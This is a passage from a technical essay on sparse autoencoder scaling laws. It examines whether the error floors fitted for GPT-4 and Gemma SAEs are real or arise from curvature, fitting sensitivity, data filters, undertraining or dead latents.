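The argument is wrong about the size of the neighbourhood. Zaher and colleagues write the residual as curvature times the squared size of the neighbourhood that a flat patch has to cover. As latents become dense, an ideal encoder can use closer ones, so the neighbourhood shrinks and the error shrinks with it. The threshold on k affects how fast the error falls, but not whether it falls to zero. Above the threshold, the code can follow the curvature as well as the flat part, and the squared error should fall as n^(−6/m) instead of n^(−4/m).

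Their claim could still be true of the method. If training left each latent active over a region of fixed size however wide the SAE became, the neighbourhoods would stop shrinking, and curvature would leave an error that more width could not remove. Showing this would require a separate argument about training or the encoder, which the appendix does not contain.

The calculation above supports the slow decline described in the paper's conclusion, but not the stronger wording of the ICML 2026 abstract. There, Zaher and colleagues describe an irreducible residual that any sparse linear approximation of a curved manifold "must leave behind", and write that the limit on SAEs is set by geometry and is "not a finite-resource ceiling". For an ideal SAE, however, the limit is one of resources, because curvature raises the error at any given width but more width removes that error.

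### Why a zero limit is little comfort

These results should not reassure anyone who wants to understand a model, because the k = 1 dictionary in the proof is a lookup table. It divides the space into tiny cells and gives each cell a latent, so the active latent indicates only which cell the activation fell into. Gao and colleagues call this kind of autoencoder "completely structure-less and uninteresting", and therefore warn that a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity is not always an improvement.

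Suppose activations encode 20 independent properties, each with ten possible values. A dictionary with one latent per value needs 200 latents and k = 20, and a person could learn what each latent means. At k = 1, perfect reconstruction requires a latent for every combination of values, or 10^20 latents. Both dictionaries have zero unexplained variance, but only the first represents each property separately.

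Even at finite width, adding latents can lower the error without finding new features. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, all equally strong and at right angles to each other, each token contains 100 of them, and k is 32. A dictionary with one latent per feature finds every feature, yet it leaves 68% of the squared length unexplained because it can use only 32 latents per token. Adding a latent for every pair of features would cut this to 36%, but it would take about 50 million more latents. In this example, an interpretability researcher would do better to raise k than to widen the dictionary.

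Wider SAEs can also encode more information about each token at the same sparsity. Gao and colleagues point out that the bottleneck becomes less restrictive as the number of latents grows, so a lower error is easier to achieve and comparisons across widths are not quite fair. At k = 32, specifying which latents are active takes about 330 bits with 16,384 latents and about 650 bits with 16 million, not counting their activation values.

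Jeong and Kim show that every signal is essentially sparse once the dictionary is exponentially large in the dimension, however small the exponent. Even random noise has a good sparse reconstruction from such a dictionary, so a good reconstruction is not evidence that the data had sparse structure. They also distinguish representing a signal from recovering the code that produced it. Representation has no true code, and a good dictionary should offer several of similar quality. Interpretability needs recovery, but the proof that the limit is zero covers only representation.

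### Many features, many rates

If the limit is zero, the bend in the published curves needs another explanation. A mixture of features that the SAE learns at different speeds would be enough to produce it.

Michaud and colleagues adapted a model by Brill, originally about how neural networks scale, to show how such a mixture behaves. They treat an SAE as having a budget of latents to share out. Feature i appears in a fraction p_i of activations, the SAE gives it n_i latents, and some loss L_i(n_i) remains on it. The total is

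L = Σ p_i · L_i(n_i), with Σ n_i = n

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy orthogonal subspaces. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions. The model also controls sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed k, so it is useful here only for the shape of the curve.

Suppose we measure only reconstruction error, and feature frequencies fall off as i^(−(1+a)). If each feature needs just one latent, the best SAE with n latents learns the n most common features, and the error on the rest falls as n^(−a), with no constant term. If instead each feature is a curved surface whose own error falls as n_i^(−b), where n_i is the number of latents assigned to it, the total error falls as n^(−a) or n^(−b), whichever is slower, again with no constant term. Brill's model has b = c/m for a surface of dimension m and some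 constant c, the same form as the rates above, where c was 2 or 4.

Both cases are pure power laws only because all features behave alike. Michaud and colleagues also simulated a mixture in which the most common feature's error fell slowly and every other feature needed one latent. When b is much smaller than a, the slow feature eventually takes most of the latents, and its error makes up most of what remains. The total error falls at close to the fast rate at first, then its decline slows towards the slow rate.

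For any sum of power laws, the log-log slope at a given width is the average of the separate exponents, weighted by each term's share of the remaining error. If the exponents differ, the slower-shrinking terms gain weight as width grows, so the curve keeps flattening but never becomes level.

An invented example shows how closely a slow power law can resemble a floor. The first curve, 0.2·(n/4,096)^(−0.25) + 0.1, is the earlier one with a floor of 0.1. The second, 0.145·(n/4,096)^(−0.31) + 0.155·(n/4,096)^(−0.04), has no floor, and its slowly decaying term has the exponent that Gao and colleagues measured on noise.

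| Width n | Power law plus constant | Two power laws, no constant |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 65,536 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.125 | 0.122 |
| 7 × 10^10 | 0.103 | 0.081 |
| 10^18 | 0.100 | 0.041 |

Up to a million latents, the two curves agree to three decimal places at every width in the table. They separate clearly only at tens of billions of latents, where the second has fallen below the asymptote of the first.

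## Statistics: can the data tell a constant from a slow decline?

The two invented curves at the end of the theory section agree to three decimal places up to a million latents, although only one of them has a floor. Measurements from real SAEs also have scatter, which makes such curves even harder to tell apart. A fitted floor is inferred from how much a curve bends over a handful of widths, and a small error in one SAE can change the apparent bend a great deal.

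### Three unknowns need three widths

At fixed sparsity, the formula L = A·n^(−α) + B has three unknowns (A, α and B), and the width n and error L of each SAE give one equation. Two widths are therefore too few to determine all three unknowns. Three widths give a single solution, which has a simple form if the widths are spaced by equal factors, as 2^12, 2^16 and 2^20 are.

Let R be the removable error at the narrowest width, and let q be the fraction of it that survives each step up in width. The three errors are

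L1 = R + B

L2 = R·q + B

L3 = R·q² + B

Subtracting neighbours eliminates B. The first drop, L1 − L2, is R(1 − q), and the second drop, L2 − L3, is q times as large, so their ratio gives q and hence the exponent. To get B, multiply out two combinations of the errors:

L1·L3 − L2² = R·B·(1 − q)²

L1 + L3 − 2·L2 = R·(1 − q)²

Dividing one by the other leaves

B = (L1·L3 − L2²) / (L1 + L3 − 2·L2)

Numerical analysts use the same formula, called Aitken's delta-squared process, to estimate the limit of a slowly converging sequence. The denominator, the first drop minus the second, is usually small, so the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the data.

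Take losses of 0.400, 0.360 and 0.324. Each is 10% below the one before, so they lie on a pure power law. The formula agrees: L1·L3 and L2² are both 0.1296, and B is zero. Now suppose that the widest SAE comes out at 0.330, less than 2% worse, perhaps because its training stopped too early. Then

B = (0.1320 − 0.1296) / (0.730 − 0.720) = 0.0024 / 0.010 = 0.24

The floor has risen from zero to 0.24, almost three quarters of the widest SAE's error. The new numbers still look plausible, with the removable error above the floor falling from 0.16 to 0.12 to 0.09.

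An equal slip in the other direction, to 0.318, gives B = 1.2. A researcher would reject this result because it is far above every measured error and requires a negative removable error, whereas the first slip gives a believable floor.

For errors that are small compared with the bend, calculus gives the general rule. If the three losses are off by e1, e2 and e3, the floor is off by about

(e3 − 2q·e2 + q²·e1) / (1 − q)²

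The table applies this to an error of 0.001 in only the widest SAE. It uses two exponents, one from the GPT-4 formula at k = 32 and one typical of the Gemma 2 2B layers.

| Factor between neighbouring widths | Total range of widths | Shift in B, α = 0.163 | Shift in B, α = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4-fold | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 16-fold | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 64-fold | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 256-fold | 0.008 | 0.002 |

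A wide range of widths makes the asymptote B much easier to estimate, and a steep exponent also helps. Even so, suppose the GPT-4 formula were exactly right at k = 32 and someone measured the error at 2^12, 2^16 and 2^20 latents, with 1% random error each time. The estimate of B would be 0.199 with a standard error of about 0.054, or a 95% interval of very roughly 0.09 to 0.31. This is roughly the precision to expect from three SAEs, and more would narrow the interval.

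The floor is also sensitive to errors at the middle width, because it depends on the curvature of the scaling curve. The middle loss enters the rule above with weight 2q, which is larger than the widest SAE's weight whenever q exceeds one half. If the middle SAE's loss is slightly too low, the estimated floor will therefore be too high. This differs from extrapolating a straight line on log-log axes, where *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that errors at the two ends of the fitted range have the largest effect and an error in the centre is not amplified.

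Three widths fit the formula exactly, so nothing is left over to test it with. The test starts at the fourth.

### A curve with no floor that yields one

Noise isn't needed to get a false floor. Consider

L(n) = 2.0·n^(−0.26) + 0.35·n^(−0.04)

which goes to zero as n grows. The amplitudes are invented, but the exponents are the ones that Gao and colleagues measured on GPT-2 small activations (about −0.26) and on 768-dimensional random noise (−0.04). Putting the values at 2^12, 2^16 and 2^20 into the three-width formula gives a floor of 0.15 and a width exponent of 0.21.

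| Width n | True curve, no floor | Fitted curve, floor of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2^12 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| 2^16 | 0.336 | 0.336 |
| 2^20 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| 2^24 | 0.206 | 0.210 |
| 2^28 | 0.174 | 0.184 |

The two curves still differ by less than 2% at sixteen times the fitted range. The true curve doesn't drop below the supposed floor until about 3.5 billion latents.

The GPT-4 SAE missing from Gao and colleagues' converged series has width 2^24. To separate these two shapes with it, they would have needed to measure its error to a precision well under 2%. They describe their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates.

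### How the exponent pays for the floor

A fit without a constant gives a smaller exponent than a fit with one. Zaher and colleagues write the difference as an exact identity. With R(n) for the removable error at width n, and n_lo and n_hi for the two widths being compared,

α (no floor) = α (floor) − log[ (1 + B/R(n_hi)) / (1 + B/R(n_lo)) ] / log(n_hi/n_lo)

R is smaller at the larger width, so the fraction in square brackets is greater than one and the correction, which the paper calls attenuation, always lowers the exponent. At the three Gemma 2 2B layers where the paper fitted both forms, the exponent with a floor stays between 0.38 and 0.40 as curvature rises, while the exponent without one falls from 0.23 to 0.12. The attenuation grows from 0.15 to 0.28. The paper interprets this to mean that curvature hardly affects the rate at which width helps and acts mainly by raising the floor.

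That may be true, but the identity isn't evidence for it, because it holds for any assumed floor. The table shows this for the two widths that every 2B layer has, 16,384 and 65,536 latents. Each row lists an assumed floor, as a share of the error at 16,384 latents, and the exponent that then reproduces both errors exactly.

| Assumed floor | Exponent, least curved layer | Exponent, most curved layer |
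|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 33% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| 64% | 1.02 | 0.40 |

The top row is consistent with curvature slowing the decline and no floor at any layer. Another possibility is that the layers have equal exponents but different floors, 33% for one and 64% for the other. Only SAEs at other widths can help distinguish these explanations, and here they do. At the least curved layer, the pure power law from the top row predicts that a million-latent SAE will have 38% of the error of the 16,384-latent one, while the curve with a 33% floor predicts 47%. This gap is large, so the choice depends mostly on the widest SAEs in the collection.

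The same trade-off appears in other fits of this kind of curve. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) reports fits of language-model loss in which changing the assumed floor mostly rescaled one exponent and left the other coefficients nearly unchanged. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the amplitude and the slope.

In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) mapped how the floor, amplitude and exponent trade off against each other by looking for every combination that fits the data almost as well as the best one. For the one-variable formula used here, these combinations form a long, curved region instead of a small patch around the best fit. In an artificial dataset, two fits within 1% of the best possible fitting loss gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss that differed by a factor of 74.6, when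 extrapolated to 300 times the largest training run. On four published sets of training runs, the estimates from fits at least as good as the standard procedure's differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation, since the standard procedure missed the best possible fitting loss by between 2% and 180%, but the artificial example shows that a large spread remains even when the optimisation is nearly perfect.

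None of those datasets involves SAEs. The formula is the same, though, and an SAE scaling curve usually has fewer points.

### What the AIC comparison can establish

Zaher and colleagues did try other shapes. At each of the six layers where they fitted a floor, they compared it with three rivals:

- two power laws, A·n^(−α) + C·n^(−β)
- a "soft knee", A·n^(−α) + B/(1 + (n/n*)^δ), in which the constant fades away beyond some width n*
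- a version with an extra quadratic term in how the coefficients depend on log k

They scored the four fits with the Akaike information criterion (AIC). For a least-squares fit with N points and p parameters, the AIC is N·ln(RSS/N) + 2p, where RSS is the sum of squared residuals. Lower is better, so an additional parameter helps only if it reduces the first term by more than 2. The constant had the best AIC at five of the six layers and was competitive at the other.

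This is real evidence that the constant is an economical description of the data. It's much weaker evidence that the curve levels off, because two of the rivals contain the constant as a special case. Setting β = 0 turns the second power law into a constant, and sending n* to infinity does the same to the soft knee. If each is fitted properly, neither can fit worse than the plain constant, and they can only lose on the penalty for extra parameters. So a win for the constant means that allowing the last term to decline didn't improve the fit by enough to pay for itself. It doesn't mean that the term isn't declining. (The quadratic term concerns sparsity and has little bearing on what happens at large widths.)

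The example with no floor shows how little AIC can detect over a realistic range. Between 2^12 and 2^20 latents, the true curve and the fitted one differ by at most about 0.14%. Suppose a researcher trains SAEs at seven widths in that range and their errors scatter by 1%. Using the wrong curve adds at most 7 × 0.14², or about 0.14, to the misfit term, while AIC adds a penalty of 2 for the parameter that would correct it. A useless parameter reduces the misfit by more than 2 by chance about one time in six. So AIC would favor the constant roughly five times in six, even though the true curve has no floor. Zaher and colleagues' five out of six is the same rate, but with several rivals and a joint fit over sparsities, I wouldn't read much into the match.

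Their comparison favoured the constant even though the method exaggerated the benefit of flexible shapes. They interpolated the errors at nine sparsities, so the points at one width are not independent. Treating them as independent makes N too large, which inflates the benefit of a more flexible shape.

The same paper also illustrates why a low AIC shouldn't settle a question about extrapolation. Zaher and colleagues separately asked whether geometry or depth better predicts each layer's width exponent. A flexible spline in depth explained 99% of the variation in both models and had the best AIC. But when they held out blocks of neighbouring layers and predicted them from the rest, the spline did worse than guessing the average, while two geometric measures, intrinsic dimension and curvature, together explained 83% of the variation in the 2B model and 96% in the 9B model. They sensibly relied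 on the held-out test. They report no such test for the floor, which would require holding out widths.

### The filters

Zaher and colleagues used two filters to discard 19 points before fitting the floors. One removes widths where the loss rises, and the other removes widths where the exponent is implausible or the decline speeds up. A third filter drops a whole sparsity if its exponent is out of line with those of its neighbours, and it removed 3 of the 49 sparsities.

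They defend the filters as consequences of the formula and "not ad hoc data cleaning". The curves do rule out such points, but measured errors scatter around a curve, and close to a floor the curve is nearly flat. By the published exponents, doubling the width from about 524,000 to a million latents at the most curved 2B layer should lower the error by only 3%. A few rises in error at such widths would be unsurprising even if the formula were exactly right. Rises also happen at smaller widths. At layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model, the 128,000-latent SAE has a higher error than the 16,000-latent one at k = 50.

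The effect on the floor depends on the filter. A wide SAE with too high a loss pushes the fitted floor up, as the loss of 0.330 did in the first example, so dropping it tends to lower the floor. A wide SAE with too low a loss makes the decline speed up, as the loss of 0.318 did, so dropping it tends to raise the floor. The two filters removed almost equal numbers of points, so the counts alone don't show whether filtering raised or lowered the floor overall.

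Any sum of power laws flattens steadily on log-log axes, with or without a constant. A filter that rejects curves whose decline speeds up therefore removes evidence for a straight line over a bent one, but it doesn't favor either a floor or a slow decline. If the fitted floors are really slow declines, the filters would not explain the error.

Zaher and colleagues say their broader results on the exponent still hold after the filtering. Refitting the six floors on all 212 points would show how much the filters affect B.

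### The case for a real floor

Defenders of the constant can reasonably answer that explaining it away requires too many coincidences. The constant improved Gao and colleagues' fits against both width and compute, and Zaher and colleagues then found it useful on different language models, with a different kind of SAE. The six layers also fall in the same order whether they are ranked by the size of the constant, by intrinsic dimension or by curvature. If a slightly undertrained widest SAE were the whole explanation, the size of the constant should vary haphazardly from layer to layer.

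The ranking of six layers is weak evidence, but the exponents from fits without a constant, which exist for all 68 layers, support the argument more firmly. A regression on curvature alone, trained on the 2B model, predicts the 9B model's exponents with an R² of 0.92, which random errors in individual SAEs would not produce.

This convinces me that the slowing is systematic, but not that the error levels off at a constant. A slow decline should also depend on geometry. On a curved surface, the error of an ideal SAE is proportional to the squared curvature and shrinks at a rate set by the intrinsic dimension, so the slowly shrinking part should be largest at the most curved layers. Over a few doublings of width, that looks like a higher asymptote. A training defect that is worse at some layers could also produce a consistent pattern.

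Outside the SAE literature, the constant has been tested more strictly and has held up. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) fitted the error of image-classifying models using only the runs below a compute threshold, then measured how well the fitted curves predicted the larger runs. The form with an irreducible error had consistently lower prediction error than the form without. This result doesn't transfer to SAEs, because image classification has an obvious source of irreducible error in ambiguous or mislabelled pictures, but the same procedure could be applied to SAE scaling curves.

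### What a sound report of a floor would contain

First, it would report B with an interval. Gao and colleagues report their coefficients without intervals. Zaher and colleagues give 95% intervals for the effect of curvature on the exponent, but not for any of the six floors.

The Chinchilla scaling law shows that a fitted constant can be unreliable. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the law in 2022 for the loss of language models, and it too has a constant plus power-law terms. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the more than 400 training runs from a plot and refitted the formula. The constant moved from 1.69 to 1.82, about four of the refit's standard errors. This was partly because the original optimiser had stopped too early, which one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The early stopping also made the published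 interval for a related quantity far too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that an interval that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

So it matters how the interval is computed. The usual method is the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, refits the curve to each sample and measures the spread of the results. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data with a bootstrap and got an interval over forty times wider than the published one. It reproduced the narrow interval when it started each refit from the finished fit instead of from scratch. This shortcut is especially likely to make the interval for a floor too narrow, because quite different floors can fit the data almost equally well, and an optimiser that starts at one of them may never reach the others.

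Resampling is harder for SAE curves because the widths are few and deliberately chosen. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* points out that a resample that drops the largest models loses the only information about that end of the curve, and that intervals computed this way come out too wide. With seven widths this would happen often. Training several SAEs at each width from different random seeds, and resampling among those, avoids the problem and also measures the scatter that all of the calculations above had to assume. Where that takes too much compute, Mlodozeniec and Frei's algorithm can be used instead. It splits the parameter space into boxes, works out the best fit that each box could possibly contain, and discards the boxes that can't compete. The remaining boxes give the full range of floors compatible with a chosen quality of fit. That range isn't a confidence interval, because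 a threshold such as "within 1% of the best" has no probability attached, but it would show how much the floor can vary while the fit stays nearly as good.

A sound report would also fit alternative forms, including one in which the last term declines slowly, and would give the fitted β with its interval. An interval from 0 to 0.05, for example, is much more informative than the statement that β = 0 had the better AIC.

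Another test is to fit the curves without the widest SAE and record what each predicts for it before looking at its measured error. How much this test can settle depends on which alternative is compared with the constant. For example, a straight power law drawn through the GPT-4 formula's values at 2^14 and 2^20 latents, with k = 32, predicts an error of 0.28 at 2^24 latents, while the formula with its constant predicts 0.30. A well-trained SAE could resolve that 6% gap. Telling the constant from a second, slow power law needs either a far wider SAE or an error bar below 1%.

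Gemma Scope already has SAEs at seven widths for layer 20 of the 9B model, so a version of this test could be run there without training new ones. Someone could fit the curve to the widths up to about 262,000 latents and forecast the errors at 524,000 and a million. Layers 9 and 31 have only three widths, so holding out the widest would leave too few to fit a floor. Even at layer 20, the points that Zaher and colleagues discarded cluster at the two widths to be forecast, so a missed forecast might reflect how Google trained the SAEs more than the shape of the curve.

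## Training: are the widest SAEs finished?

A wide SAE needs more training tokens than a narrow one to reach its best error. If researchers train every width on the same number of tokens, or raise the number too slowly as width increases, the widest SAEs finish training too early and their errors are too high. The scaling curve then flattens at its wide end, much as it would near an error floor.

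The effect of unfinished training depends on how the excess error changes with width. If every SAE in a series stops 2% above the error it would eventually reach, the whole curve moves up by 2% and keeps its shape, so the excess creates no false floor. If every SAE instead stops 0.01 above that error, the fitted floor B rises by 0.01, because B is the part of the error that is the same at every width. An excess that grows with width distorts the fitted floor most, because it bends the curve. In the three-width example in the statistics section, an excess of less than 2% in the widest SAE alone created a floor of 0.24.

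The excess probably grows as SAEs get wider, because the average latent gets a smaller share of the training data. Each token activates about k latents however wide the SAE is, and a latent learns mostly from the tokens that activate it.

### What convergence took for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens their SAEs needed grew with the number of latents, n, as about n^0.6 for GPT-2 small and n^0.65 for GPT-4, so each doubling of the width took roughly 50 to 60% more tokens. Between 16,384 and a million latents, the GPT-4 rule multiplies the tokens by 15 and the latents by 64. They point out that such a rule must eventually fail, because the tokens per latent would shrink towards zero. Extrapolating it to much larger widths therefore probably underestimates the tokens needed.

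Their definition of convergence, training "within some ε" of the final error, doesn't specify ε. The form of the tolerance also matters. If training stops once the error falls by less than a set amount per billion tokens, a wide SAE, which improves more slowly, stops with more improvement left. A tolerance set as a percentage of the final error would avoid this problem.

Two other results suggest that the converged errors are fairly trustworthy. On GPT-2 small, different batch sizes led to the same converged error once the other settings suited each size. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, substantially affected the compute-limited runs but not the converged ones.

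Leaving the 16-million-latent SAE out of the fit was right because it had not reached its convergence budget after 40 billion tokens. Including an unfinished SAE at the widest point would have made the curve look flatter than it is.

### The Gemma Scope schedule

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) gives the token budgets for the SAEs behind the Gemma floors. The 16,384-latent SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens, the million-latent ones on 16 billion, and those in between on 8 billion. Zaher and colleagues compare these budgets with the GPT-4 rule. If 4 billion tokens were just enough at 16,384 latents, the rule would require about 60 billion at a million, so the million-latent SAEs would have received roughly a quarter of the tokens they needed. The table extends the calculation to the other widths.

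| Width | Tokens used | Tokens under the n^0.65 rule | Share of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6.3 billion | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15.5 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 24 billion | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 60 billion | 27% |

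By this measure, the SAEs with 524,288 latents are the furthest from finished, slightly further than the million-latent ones. At an L0 of 50, the average latent was active about 12 million times during training in the narrowest SAE and about 760,000 times in the widest.

Zaher and colleagues filtered out some points before fitting their floors. Those points cluster at these same two widths, which they attribute to the training schedule. This is plausible, because the best wide dictionary can't do worse than the best narrow one, since it can leave its extra latents unused. An error that rises with width must therefore come from training or from measurement. But the filters catch only the SAEs that are bad enough to break the expected shape. A million-latent SAE whose error ended 4% too high could easily pass, and would raise the fitted floor.

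Lieberum and colleagues also used one learning rate for every width, but Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate that still converges falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of latents. Over this range of widths, that is a factor of eight. If the common rate was too high for the widest SAEs, training them on more tokens at that rate wouldn't have fixed them. The million-latent SAEs were also trained with a different range of sparsity penalties, so they differ from the narrower SAEs in more than width. Four of the six layers with fitted floors have only three widths, so how much the curve bends in those layers depends on the million-latent SAEs.

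The 60 billion figure could be too high, though. It assumes that the 16,384-latent SAEs had only just finished at 4 billion tokens, but in the experiments below, SAEs of that size on another model stopped improving much earlier.

### Dead latents and effective width

Dead latents can also bend a scaling curve, because they make an SAE's effective width smaller than its nominal width. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. The 34-million-latent SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had about 12 million live latents.

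Suppose the error follows a pure power law in the number of live latents, with an exponent of 0.25 and no floor. The three widths below are 32 times apart, and the widest has the same share of live latents as the Claude SAE, about 35%.

| Nominal width | Live latents | Error if all were live | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 32,768 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
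| 33,554,432 | 11.7 million | 0.071 | 0.092 |

Plotting the actual errors against nominal width and solving for the floor gives B = 0.055, nearly 60% of the widest SAE's error, and an exponent of 0.32 instead of 0.25. The same errors plotted against live latents fall on a straight line on log-log axes, with no floor. If only 7% of the widest SAE's latents were dead, as in Gao and colleagues' 16-million-latent SAE, the false floor would be about 0.004.

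Counting live latents doesn't fully solve the problem, because a live latent can be nearly useless. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues often found pairs of frequently active latents that pointed in almost opposite directions, and one seemed to cancel the other's errors. They suspect the optimisation failed in these cases.

### Tokens and distinct activations

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) test undertraining most directly in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token, at four widths from 16,000 to 128,000. Each SAE trained on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion tokens. Some runs used a fresh activation for every token, and others reused a smaller stored set as many as 128 times.

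Replaying activations does not make up for a lack of distinct ones. A feature that occurs in one token in ten million has about a 14% chance of being absent from a set of 20 million tokens, and an SAE can't learn an absent feature by replaying that set. When 128 million training tokens were drawn from only a million distinct activations, the SAEs with 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 latents left 42.0%, 41.3% and 41.4% of the variance unexplained. With fresh activations throughout, the 64,000-latent SAE left 33.5%, so the first scaling curve is flat because of a shortage of distinct data.

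The number of distinct activations an SAE needed roughly doubled each time its width doubled. At the largest budget, it was 20 to 40 million for 16,000 latents and 160 to 320 million for 128,000. Koriagin and colleagues count an SAE as having enough when its explained variance comes within 0.005 of the best run, which is a loose standard for estimating a floor. If the number keeps growing in proportion to width, a million latents would need 1.3 to 2.6 billion distinct activations, far fewer than the 16 billion tokens that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. The Gemma Scope SAEs therefore probably saw enough distinct activations, although they may still have had too few updates.

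The next table shows the unexplained variance of the best run at each width and budget. The bottom row gives the floor calculated from the 16,000-, 32,000- and 64,000-latent SAEs, using the three-width formula from the statistics section.

| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Fall in error from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.2% |
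| 32,000 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 | 0.2% |
| 64,000 | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 | 1.2% |
| 128,000 | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 | 3.0% |
| Floor from the three narrower widths | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.22 | |

The two narrowest SAEs had stopped improving by 640 million tokens, but the widest was still improving at 1.28 billion. The apparent floor fell by a third when the training budget grew tenfold and the language model, layer and sparsity stayed the same. The exact values are unreliable because these are single runs, and an error of 0.001 in the 64,000-latent SAE would move the floor by about 0.02. Still, we would expect the floor to fall with more training if the widest SAEs were undertrained.

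Koriagin and colleagues also fitted a scaling law with a separate term for limited data. In terms of unexplained variance, it reads

L = 0.240 + 0.328·D^(−0.486) + 0.440·N^(−0.477)

Here D is the width in thousands of latents and N is the number of training activations in millions, discounted for replay. With these units, the formula reproduces the measured errors. At a fixed token budget the last term is the same for every width, so a fit without it would include its value in the floor. The term adds 0.043 at 128 million tokens and 0.014 at 1.28 billion.

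The fitted floor of 0.24 may be partly undertraining rather than a real constant, even though the law includes a term for limited data. For fresh activations, that term doesn't depend on width, so the law can't represent undertraining that grows with width. It predicts that going from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens will lower the error by about 0.006 for every SAE, but the measured fall was 0.0008 at 16,000 latents and 0.0087 at 128,000. The same weakness showed when Koriagin and colleagues fitted the law to the three narrower widths and predicted the fourth. The prediction worked at 1.28 billion tokens but was less accurate at the smaller budgets, where the widest SAE was furthest from finished.

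### Can undertraining explain the whole constant?

Undertraining would have to be severe to explain the fitted floors for Gemma. If the error at the least curved of the three Gemma 2 2B layers with fitted floors follows a power law with no floor, and the two narrowest SAEs there are fully trained, the published exponents imply that the million-latent SAE's error is about 22% above its converged value. At the most curved layer, the excess would have to be about 17%. In the Llama experiments, the 128,000-latent SAE was 17% worse with a tenth of the largest budget than with all of it, and 3% worse with half. The error of a million-latent SAE trained with a quarter of its convergence budget might therefore be several percent too high, which probably isn't enough to remove the floor but is enough to change its size. An excess of 5% at the least curved layer would mean the true floor is about a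 fifth lower than the fitted one.

The training schedule also doesn't explain why the floors differ between layers, since it was the same for every layer. Layers could still converge at different speeds, and Gao and colleagues found that earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens. If that pattern holds in the 9B model, undertraining would raise the floor most at layer 9, the earliest of the three layers, but the highest floor is at layer 20.

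The strongest evidence against undertraining as a full explanation is that Gao and colleagues needed the constant for the series they had trained to convergence. This rules out the crude version, in which nobody trained the wide SAEs on enough tokens, but it is less decisive than it sounds because the bend in the GPT-4 curve is so slight. At k = 32 and 2^20 latents, the formula is only about 3% above a straight power law drawn through its values at 2^14 and 2^17 latents. If the narrower SAEs had converged but the widest had stopped 3% above its converged error, the curve would bend the same way without a floor.

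That is as much as the widest Llama SAE gained from its last doubling of tokens. Gao and colleagues were trying to avoid such a shortfall, so undertraining probably left less error in their series. Undertraining is unlikely to account for all of the GPT-4 constant. But they needed to keep this error well below 1% at every width to measure the constant with any precision, and "within some ε" doesn't establish that they did.

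### Is there a matched family of SAEs?

No public SAE family from 2025 or 2026 seems to offer several widths trained to the same standard of convergence on a real language model. *Llama Scope* (2024) has two widths, too few to estimate a floor. The obvious candidate is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the successor to Gemma Scope. It covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four layers of each model, it has residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and a million latents, at target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150.

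This set is in some ways better for fitting floors. Twenty layers have four widths each, and the new sparsity penalty steers every SAE towards a chosen L0, so comparing widths at equal sparsity should take less interpolation. McDougall and colleagues also trained extra random seeds for one combination of width and L0, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs.

But they kept largely to the original training method, including the single learning rate, and don't describe a convergence test for each width. They also added a penalty on frequently active latents and used Matryoshka training, which trains the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, as well as training the whole dictionary to do so. Both changes compete with the goal of reducing the whole dictionary's reconstruction error, possibly by different amounts at different widths. A floor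 fitted to these SAEs would therefore reflect the training objective as well as the activations.

The Llama grid comes closest to a matched family. It trains every width on the same token budgets, which shows how much each gains from more tokens, but its widest SAE has only 128,000 latents and had not converged when training ended. Zaher and colleagues name convergence-matched training on real activations as the natural next step. Replaying stored activations would reduce the storage this requires. Koriagin and colleagues put the full set of activations for a 1.28-billion-token run at 9.54 TiB, while their 128,000-latent SAE needed a stored set of only 1.19 TiB. If the need for distinct activations keeps doubling with width, a million-latent SAE on the same layer would need roughly 10 to 20 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues stored about 100 TiB of activations for a single location in Gemma 2 9B.

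## Taking apart the error that remains

A scaling curve shows only the size of an SAE's error. The error for each activation x is a vector, x − x̂, which holds more information than its size. Engels and colleagues studied these vectors in three language models and found that a simple linear formula predicts much of the error.

### Predicting the error from the activation

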